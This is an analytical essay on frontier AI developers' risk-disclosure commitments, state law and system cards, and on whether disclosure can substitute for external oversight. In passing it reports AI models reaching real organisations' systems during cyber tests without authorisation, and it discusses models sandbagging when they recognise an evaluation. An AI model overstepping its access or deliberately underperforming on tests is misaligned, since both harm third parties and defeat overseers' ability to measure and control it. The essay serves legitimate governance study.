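# Transparency Commitments by AI Developers on Catastrophic and Dual-Use Risks, and Whether Disclosure Can Replace External Oversight

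## What disclosure and oversight each do

Companies that build advanced AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish documents about how those models could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack on their own. A transparency commitment is a developer's public promise to disclose specified information about these risks or how it manages them. External oversight is scrutiny of the developer by people it does not control, who have some access or power of their own. Much of the debate over how to govern dangerous AI is about how far transparency commitments can replace external oversight.

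When a company discloses that its new model could help someone attack a hospital's computers or build a weapon, it at least gives the public a warning. Developers have issued several, some of which were collected in *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an opinion piece on the news site Transformer. Anthropic and OpenAI had described frontier models as "on the cusp" of helping non-experts create bioweapons, and Google thought its Gemini model might become dangerously skilled at cyberattacks within months. By September 2026, developers were also warning of risks to humanity as a whole, and ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what the companies had to gain by these warnings. The public still has to work out whether such a warning is complete and accurate, and who can act on it if the company doesn't.

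The main dates are these:

- July 21, 2023: seven companies accept the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
- May 21, 2024: sixteen companies accept the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
- January 1, 2026: California's SB 53 takes effect, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).
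- July 16 and 21, 2026: Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reports a break-in, and OpenAI then traces it to its own models. Both dates are in the account by Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.
- July 30, 2026: Anthropic discloses three incidents of a similar kind, and in September a fourth.

### The terms

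California's SB 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that destroys or damages more than $1 billion worth of property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. For example, a model that could coach an amateur through releasing a nerve agent on a crowded train would pose such a risk.

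Fifty-one serious injuries meet the definition's threshold even if no one dies, but fifty do not, although some summaries, including Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, give the threshold as "50 or more". A model that helps with ten thousand small frauds falls outside the definition, however large the total loss, because no single incident reaches the threshold. The definition also excludes a model whose contribution is information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

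A dual-use capability can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and skill with software flaws is the standard example. In May 2026, researchers from Berkeley and other institutions published ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a real, reported vulnerability in popular software into a working attack. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed 157, according to results Willison quoted. Software maintainers want this skill because it shows them which flaw to repair first. Attackers want it too, and a model's score is the same whichever group uses it.

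Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose models. Each law sets its own threshold. SB 53 counts anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. An example is a model that writes code for the company's own engineers before any customer can use it. Such models often run with fewer safeguards than the public versions, and may have permission to change code or launch the training of other models. The evaluation group Apollo Research had already argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies use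 models this way, sometimes for a long time before releasing them. California's statute covers the practice but calls it "internal use", because it reserves "deploy" for giving a model to third parties.

### One test result, three readers

People use risk disclosures to make different decisions. Drawing on long experience of corporate sustainability reporting, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that no single report will satisfy every reader, since a benchmark score may be useful to an AI researcher but mean little to an investor or a policymaker. For severe risks, the most important audiences are the public, a government body, and outside evaluators whom the developer selects. Companies already made a similar distinction in the Seoul commitments. They promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets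 to a degree disproportionate to the benefit, and promised more detail to "trusted actors" such as their home governments.

In a hypothetical example, a developer gives its model, Kestrel, 200 known flaws in widely used software and asks for working attacks. Kestrel produces 60 with its safeguards off and 8 with them on. Two of the 60 work against software that runs water-treatment plants. The developer's own engineers are already using the version without safeguards.

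The public reads about this in a system card, the report on testing and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. In it, the developer might write that Kestrel exploits known flaws far more often than its predecessor and that safeguards block most attempts, and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer leaves out the water plants, with good reason, because attackers read system cards. SB 53 permits the omission on grounds such as public safety and trade secrets, but the developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

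A government body may receive information that the public never sees. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page directs them to a confidential portal. If Kestrel's developer has assessed that risk, an official in Sacramento can learn about the engineers and their unguarded model. The public cannot, because late amendments to the bill removed these assessments from public disclosure, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Even the official may not learn much, because the law requires only the summary and not the underlying evaluation data, as Kwon and Casper point out.

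Outside evaluators can examine Kestrel most closely. They might work with the model without its safeguards, read the logs of all 200 attempts and try flaws that the developer did not think of. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant such access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper proposes that auditors publish redacted findings and give the full ones to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Without such an arrangement, officials with some legal power see only a summary, and the evaluators who know Kestrel best have no power to stop it.

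### Four tasks

Oversight involves four tasks: finding out what a developer has not volunteered, checking its claims, deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and compelling a change. Publication can replace oversight only if all four still get done, either by the developer or by readers using what it publishes. Kestrel's system card partly accomplishes a couple of them.

Even a fully candid developer can disclose only the incidents it has found, and someone reading its system card can't tell whether others are missing. After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber tests and found three cases in which models had reached the systems of real organisations. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reported that two of the three organisations had no idea until Anthropic told them.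 This counts in favour of disclosure, since one company's admission led another to search its own records. But the search missed a fourth case, which KSL reported in *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

The difficulty is worse for internal deployment, because there are no customers or competitors to notice problems. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight requires information "that only oversight could compel".

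**Checking.** The published report does better here, up to a point. Once Kestrel is on sale, outsiders can attack the guarded version themselves and see whether 8 successes in 200 is believable. They cannot rerun the test that gave 60, because nobody outside has the unguarded model. If the developer published only that its safeguards "substantially reduce" the risk, outsiders would have no number to test. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation nonprofit METR, thinks such vagueness is usual. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) calls companies' claims about losing control of AI far too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly.

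Cotra's remedy is for developers and the evaluators who investigate them to publish much more, including concrete evidence and methods as well as conclusions. Outside scientists could then form their own view of the hard judgement calls and tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. This is probably the strongest case anyone has made for disclosure. Cotra concedes that the scientists would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie outright. Published evidence lets readers check whether the conclusions follow from the observations, but they must still trust that the observations are reported truthfully.

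Sources disagree about how much verification California's law adds. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The advocacy group ARI objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says the law empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. But it also calls on California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, so both sources agree that the state's means of verification need work.

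**Deciding.** Kestrel's developer has concluded that 8 successes in 200 is acceptable. Its report establishes that the developer holds this view, and perhaps what threshold it used, but the manager of a water plant might want a different threshold. Under the Seoul commitments, the companies themselves set the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, with input from governments "as appropriate", and SB 53 likewise has each large developer describe its own thresholds. Better information would improve the argument between the developer and the plant manager, but it can't determine which of them gets to decide. This matters because developers and outsiders stand to gain and lose different things. Cotra observes that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else and have much less to gain from speed than a company's employees do. Standards they helped write would therefore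 probably trade safety against speed differently.

**Compelling.** Suppose an outsider shows that the guarded Kestrel succeeds 40 times in 200. The developer may fix it, out of conscience or because customers and newspapers are asking, but publishing does not oblige it to. SB 53 gives the published promise some legal force, since a large developer must comply with its own safety framework, the policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do about them. A state lawyer could therefore hold Kestrel's developer to that policy, but the developer decides how strict the policy is. Amendments to the bill also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

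### Replacing oversight, or feeding it

People who call for transparency may mean that disclosure can replace oversight, so that if developers publish enough, nobody needs to inspect them or hold legal power over them. Or they may mean that disclosure gives evidence to the people who inspect developers and make decisions about them. The two claims are easy to confuse because both support the demand for longer and franker reports, but they fail under different conditions. The first fails for a given risk if oversight of that risk requires even one task that publication cannot do. That would not defeat the second claim, which would be undermined if the reports were uninformative or if they reassured legislators so much that inspections were never required.

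Few writers argue outright that disclosure can replace external oversight. Transformer comes nearest, calling transparency "the only viable check" on companies where binding regulation is absent, and it quotes Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, praising disclosure as a lighter touch than regulation. But Transformer is defending disclosure as second best to binding regulation, and Wildeford also complains in the article that the companies both do the homework and grade it. Brundage and colleagues explicitly reject replacement. "Transparency alone cannot enable well-calibrated trust", they write, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would presumably gain from more auditing, so their argument needs close scrutiny, but the omission of water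 plants from Kestrel's system card suggests that it is sound.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see disclosure as an input to future oversight, with SB 53 generating the evidence that later laws will need. Even Cotra, who asks for more publication than anyone else, wants it so that the industry can agree on shared technical standards, which someone would then have to enforce on every company.

Politics in 2026 has moved in the same direction. The full name of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress listed in the references of *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), includes "National Transparency" and "Independent Evaluation" as separate items. In September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).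 The developers do not seem to be claiming that their own reports are enough.

Replacing external oversight with disclosure could still be right for some risks. It is most likely to work where outsiders can get the same model, repeat the test, and buy from another developer if they dislike the result. The version of Kestrel that customers can buy comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but the version the engineers are using does not.

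## What a promise to publish risks commits a developer to

Suppose that Kestrel's developer had promised, a year before the model existed, to "be transparent about serious risks". Readers could not tell whether its system card kept that promise, because the promise leaves open whether it covers the water plants or the unguarded version that the engineers use. To hold a company to its promise, outsiders need to know what it will disclose, what event triggers the disclosure, how soon the disclosure must follow, which exceptions apply, and what happens if the company doesn't deliver. For example, the developer could have promised to publish the number of working attacks within 30 days of first using any model, inside the company or outside it, to withhold only the names of targets, and to withdraw the model if it missed the deadline.

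Real promises are looser than that, including the White House commitments and the ones that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced at Seoul. Developers have also written policies of their own, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is among the most detailed about publication. The three compare like this:

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
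|---|---|---|---|
| What the company discloses | Capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety tests | How it is carrying out its other safety commitments | Evidence on each severe risk, safeguards, an overall judgement of risk |
| Trigger | A significant new public release | None, apart from the first safety framework | The calendar, or a significantly more capable or riskier model |
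| Deadline | None | February 2025 for the framework, none afterwards | Every 3–6 months, or 30 days for a riskier internal model |
| Exceptions | Test results that would be irresponsible to publish | Information that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets | Law, intellectual property, public safety, privacy and unlisted reasons |
| If the company fails | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | Internal investigation and a report to the board |

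### The joint commitments

The companies' 2023 joint text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, covered only generative models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies promised to publish what Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) calls "transparency reports" on these models. A company could publish its report a year after the release without breaking the commitment, and a model kept for its own engineers needed no report. The companies also decided which releases were significant enough to require one. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments called for some third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

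At Seoul the companies promised public transparency about how they assess risks, set thresholds and govern themselves. Because this promise covers only process, a company could arguably keep it without publishing any test results. The promise also has a broad exception for information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* quotes the exception's limit as "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but it isn't clear whether this limit applies to both kinds of information. If it applies only to commercial secrets, a company can withhold anything that would increase risk at all. Either way, the company decides whether the exception applies and need not tell the public that it has used it. Kestrel's developer could tell its home government about the water plants and the engineers' version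 but leave both out of the system card, and readers of the card couldn't tell that anything was missing.

By September 2026, the consequences of breaking such a promise had barely changed. That month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". The pact is one page long and refers only vaguely to future laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", with some of the checking left to outside evaluators and independent boards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start".

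### What the companies' own policies promise

Anthropic's policy settles more of the five questions. The company must publish a risk report, its periodic account of the evidence on severe risk, every three to six months, whether or not it has released anything. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage, or of automating AI research, than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. But engineers may have been using the model for some time before the company makes that determination.

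The policy lists four grounds for redaction, but it introduces them with "include but are not limited to", so Anthropic can redact on other grounds. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists, so readers can count them, and must try to give a brief reason for each. This is more than the Seoul companies promised.

If someone at Anthropic thinks the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy, they can report it anonymously, and the company must investigate and give its board quarterly updates. When it confirms a violation that matters for safety, it must tell the board and "may" tell the public. It also commissions an outside check of its procedures about once a year. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework, but Anthropic says it handles the state's requirements in separate documents. A promise found only in the Responsible Scaling Policy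 may therefore have no legal force.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised less about timing. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to publish, for major deployments, the scope of its testing, the results for each category of severe risk and its reasons for deploying. It kept the right to redact or summarise this information to protect safety or intellectual property, and it decided which deployments counted as major. Google DeepMind committed to less. In its Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2025, the company said only that it would "aim to share" information with government authorities if a model reached one of its critical capability levels and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Google does publish model cards, its name for system cards, but the framework's disclosure clause would not oblige it to tell the public what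 it had told the government.

### From promising to stop to promising to publish

At Seoul the companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds, a much stronger commitment than publication. Anthropic had made a similar promise earlier, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. According to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

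On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. It now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the strictest safeguards are among the recommendations, which Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" "unilaterally". The additions are mostly public documents, namely the risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals against which the company publicly grades itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, presents the reports and the roadmap as compensation for the changes. It also notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any safeguard already in place.

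Part of the promise to stop remains in an appendix. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that could automate AI research, it will delay its own such model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. Its remaining promise to stop therefore depends partly on how much its competitors disclose.

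Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly by arguing that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The employee also accepted in the essay that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

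Critics treated Anthropic's commitments as binding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke them, and that some now put no value on any developer's safety promises. He asks why any other developer should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

The collective action argument is a reasonable case against pausing alone, but a weaker excuse for having promised to, because Anthropic already had powerful competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, and the revised policy removes much of the obligation in those circumstances. Publishing a report costs far less than giving up a model's revenue, which helps explain why the promise to publish has lasted better. OpenAI had made a comparable move in April 2025, when it reserved the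 right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One condition it set was that it would publicly acknowledge the change.

Anthropic nevertheless announced on November 30, 2026, that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. The pause is good evidence that the company was still willing to stop after it dropped the promise. But outsiders have little to hold it to if it decides to resume, and a pause on general release doesn't necessarily stop people inside the company from using the models. Amodei seems to want something firmer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls for laws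 on risk assessment, auditing and the pace of development, and describes Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps that the company hopes to formalise.

### Have companies kept their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, AIES 2025) is the most systematic attempt to check whether companies kept these commitments. The researchers turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded the sixteen companies that had accepted them on what each had publicly disclosed about its behaviour. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numerical files that contain a trained model, from theft. The average there was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

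A company that scores zero for protecting model weights has given the public no evidence that it is keeping its word, though it may have excellent security and say nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. A low score on the commitment to report publicly, however, comes close to proving a breach, because the company promised to publish. A high score doesn't prove compliance, since a company can earn one by describing good practices that it follows badly. The researchers sensibly concluded that companies making public commitments should also disclose, in a form others can verify, how they meet them.

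The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies more broadly. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a questionnaire, which five of the companies returned. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded each domain from A to F, deciding for themselves how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

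All three leading companies did best on information sharing, where Anthropic earned a B+ and the other two a B-. They did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling much more powerful systems, and none scored above a D+. The companies with the best reports therefore lack plans that the reviewers find adequate. The information-sharing grade is an imperfect measure of disclosure, because it partly reflects agreement with the graders. Its ten indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised.

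The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", in some cases by making them depend on competitors, and reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. The companies were publishing fuller frameworks in the same period, but the Future of Life Institute found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It recommended, for instance, that OpenAI commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

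### Late and missing system cards

Anyone can check whether a developer has published a document, while grades depend on judgement. On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. Google said in TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) that it considered the release experimental and would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a card on April 16, about three weeks after people began using the model. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them.

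OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson said that the model was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate one, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). That description is fair, because OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models. It also fits the White House text, which covers only models beyond the existing frontier. Google's explanation is harder to accept, since an experimental model can give the same dangerous help as a finished one. But both companies relied on a loosely defined condition for publishing, and each decided for itself whether that condition had been met.

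xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had less room for interpretation because it had set itself a date. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said that it would issue a revised version within three months. May 10 came and went, and TechCrunch's *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025) found no acknowledgement of the missed deadline on the company's official channels. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but it didn't publish the results at the time. The framework and a model card for Grok 4 both arrived on August 20. Critics could show that xAI was late only because it had named a deadline, which gives a cautious company a reason not to name one.

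Still, promises with dates can work well. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until January 1, 2027 to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. The method was meant to match all the participants in its public bounty programme combined, and the company was only moderately confident of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on October 6, nearly three months early. Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself, but outsiders can see what it set out to do and when.

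### The right to rewrite

A developer that is about to miss its own standard can also change the standard. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and disclosed several shortfalls. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the safety margin that the policy described. The company judged the resulting risk to be minimal, which is plausible, and it deserves credit for disclosing the shortfalls. Because it thought the three-month interval led to rushed work, it then extended the interval to six months, a deadline the late evaluations would have met with almost three months to spare.

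In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before developing models that needed the level below. On May 14 it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, saying that the relevant threats didn't require that protection. Eight days later it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic therefore never had to meet the stricter version, though the timing doesn't prove that its stated reason was false.

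A developer can alter a disclosure duty by redefining a term, without editing the clause that sets out the duty. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. The company revised that threshold in April 2026 and again in July. One of the threshold's two tests is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. The July revision made clear that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic says the threshold has proved hard to define and argues that it should capture the onset of runaway self-improvement. That may well be right, but the revision also makes it clearer that a model could greatly speed up research without making outside review compulsory.

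Some 2026 changes strengthened the policy. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects part of Anthropic's board, has been able to request external reviews, and in July the company made disclosing redactions a formal requirement. In the same revision, however, it stopped guaranteeing that all regular-clearance staff could read the completely unredacted report, and instead guaranteed this to at least 200 employees. The policy relies on those readers to object if the public version misleads.

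Anthropic publishes old versions of the policy, with changes marked in most of the recent ones, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on what changed since the previous report. Outsiders can therefore reconstruct what the company used to promise, but they have no say in changes to the policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic has to publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may not learn that a promise has been dropped until the day it stops applying.

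## What a risk report must contain to be checked

Suppose Kestrel's developer keeps its promises and publishes on time, and its system card includes the claim "Kestrel cannot take over a company's network without human help." Readers can check that claim only if the developer also describes the test behind it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 things that a developer should report about a test of chemical or biological skill, and many of them apply to tests of hacking too.

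### From the test to the published sentence

The developer is concerned about a criminal with little training who points Kestrel at a medium-sized company and leaves it running overnight, so it builds a mock network of that kind for the test. If the card leaves this out, readers may think the sentence also covers a foreign intelligence service attacking a power grid, which the developer never tested. A sample task would also help readers. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 gave results for 33 private questions about biological weapons without showing one. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) object in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or only factual recall.

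The card also has to identify which version of Kestrel the developer tested. An early version may lack skills that the finished model has, and a version with safeguards may fail only because it refuses. Without this information, readers can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or refuses to use it. This matters because an attacker may find a way around a refusal.

Elicitation means the tools and effort that go into drawing out a model's ability. Kestrel had a command line, common hacking software and two hours per attempt, and it might have done better with ten. If the card omits these details, readers can't tell whether a poor result reflects the model's limits or too little effort by the developer.

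The format of a test can matter as much as the tools. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the earlier o1 had both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, made both models identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended format after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it. But a reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

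Kestrel made 50 attempts and never succeeded. If the card left out the number of attempts, readers couldn't tell whether Kestrel had tried 50 times or three. Readers also need to know how people did on the same task. If six out of ten professional security testers broke into the mock network, Kestrel's failure is informative, but if none of them did, the network may have been too hard for anyone. High scores also need a comparison. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the expert scores came from a harder format than Gemini's, which makes Gemini look better by comparison, but the results still give a very different picture from Google's.

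Before the test, the developer should decide what result would change its conclusion about the model. If it sets the threshold afterwards, it can pick one that the model already meets. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to explain what a result can prove. For example, failing an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks a skill, but passing one may prove little.

Finally, going from "no successes in 50 attempts on this network" to "cannot" requires a judgement. Readers need to know how the developer reached it, whether anyone disagreed, and what evidence would prove it wrong. Otherwise they can't tell whether the claim is based on the test or on an engineer's hunch. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of detail a developer could give outside evaluators about its internal tests. The lowest consists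 of assertions, the next adds methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and the highest includes full reports and transcripts. Kestrel's sentence, published alone, would be at the lowest level.

### What fifty failures prove

Fifty failures in a row don't show that Kestrel's success rate is zero. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

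p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 50 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 5.8%, because a model that succeeded 5.8% of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of failing all 50. If the developer had decided in advance that any rate above 1% was dangerous, 50 attempts could not have shown that Kestrel was below the threshold. Showing that with the same confidence would have taken about 300 attempts with no successes.

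A low attack success rate may not be reassuring either, because an attacker can keep trying. At 5.8% per attempt, an attacker has about an even chance of at least one success after 12 attempts. At 1%, the same chance takes about 70 attempts, which software can easily make overnight.

The attempts also have to be independent samples of what readers care about. If the mock network contains one odd obstacle that always stops Kestrel, readers learn little more from 50 attempts than from one about how Kestrel would do on other companies' networks.

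Neither bound holds for Kestrel's real ability if the developer failed to elicit that ability. Suppose Kestrel almost never succeeds in two hours but succeeds 30% of the time in ten. The developer could run 3,000 two-hour attempts and get an upper bound of 0.1%, which would be correct for two-hour attempts but far too low for an attacker who lets Kestrel run for ten hours. The bounds also fail if Kestrel behaves differently when it recognises a test, for instance by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Running more attempts wouldn't help, because they would all measure its behaviour under test. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A developer therefore needs separate evidence that it tried hard to elicit the skill and that the model behaves the same way when it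 doesn't suspect a test.

### Reading a real system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has enough detail for a reader to follow most of these steps. Both are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has stricter safeguards, while Anthropic gives Mythos only to users it has vetted.

The card describes two threats from chemical and biological weapons. In the first, which Anthropic calls CB-1, the model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon. In the second, CB-2, the model replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind.

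For CB-1, Anthropic used three automated tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on that test, while human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic treats any score at or above the experts' average as notable. Readers therefore have a baseline and a threshold, and they can see that the threshold is no longer much use for telling models apart, because the two previous models Anthropic lists exceeded it by a similar margin.

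It is harder to work out which version of the model Anthropic tested. The company writes in its summary of findings that it ran all the evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that several scores on tests of this kind came from an earlier version without safeguards, because refusals had been lowering the results. Even the earlier version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, though Anthropic believes this doesn't significantly affect its conclusions. Anthropic doesn't make clear which version scored 0.58. It describes the score as a mean across all trials but doesn't give the number of trials, and it refers readers to earlier cards for details of the tests. McCaslin and colleagues give no credit for information in another document, because they want readers to have the evidence in one place.

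After updating the software for the virology test, Anthropic published results from both the old and new versions, a small but very useful disclosure. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, while Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55 on the new one. Anthropic considers these differences meaningless, which seems right, and readers now know to ignore gaps of a few points. Without the comparison, they might have thought that Mythos 5.1, at 0.58, was slightly less dangerous than its predecessor.

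Anthropic states its judgement on CB-1 with three different degrees of confidence. In the executive summary, it judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the findings, it writes that this is "difficult to say with full confidence" and that it has treated earlier models as having these capabilities as a precaution. After the test results, it concludes only that the model "may cross" the threshold. This inconsistency probably does little harm, because Anthropic applies the CB-1 safeguards regardless. But someone quoting the card could make the company sound certain or doubtful, depending on which passage they chose.

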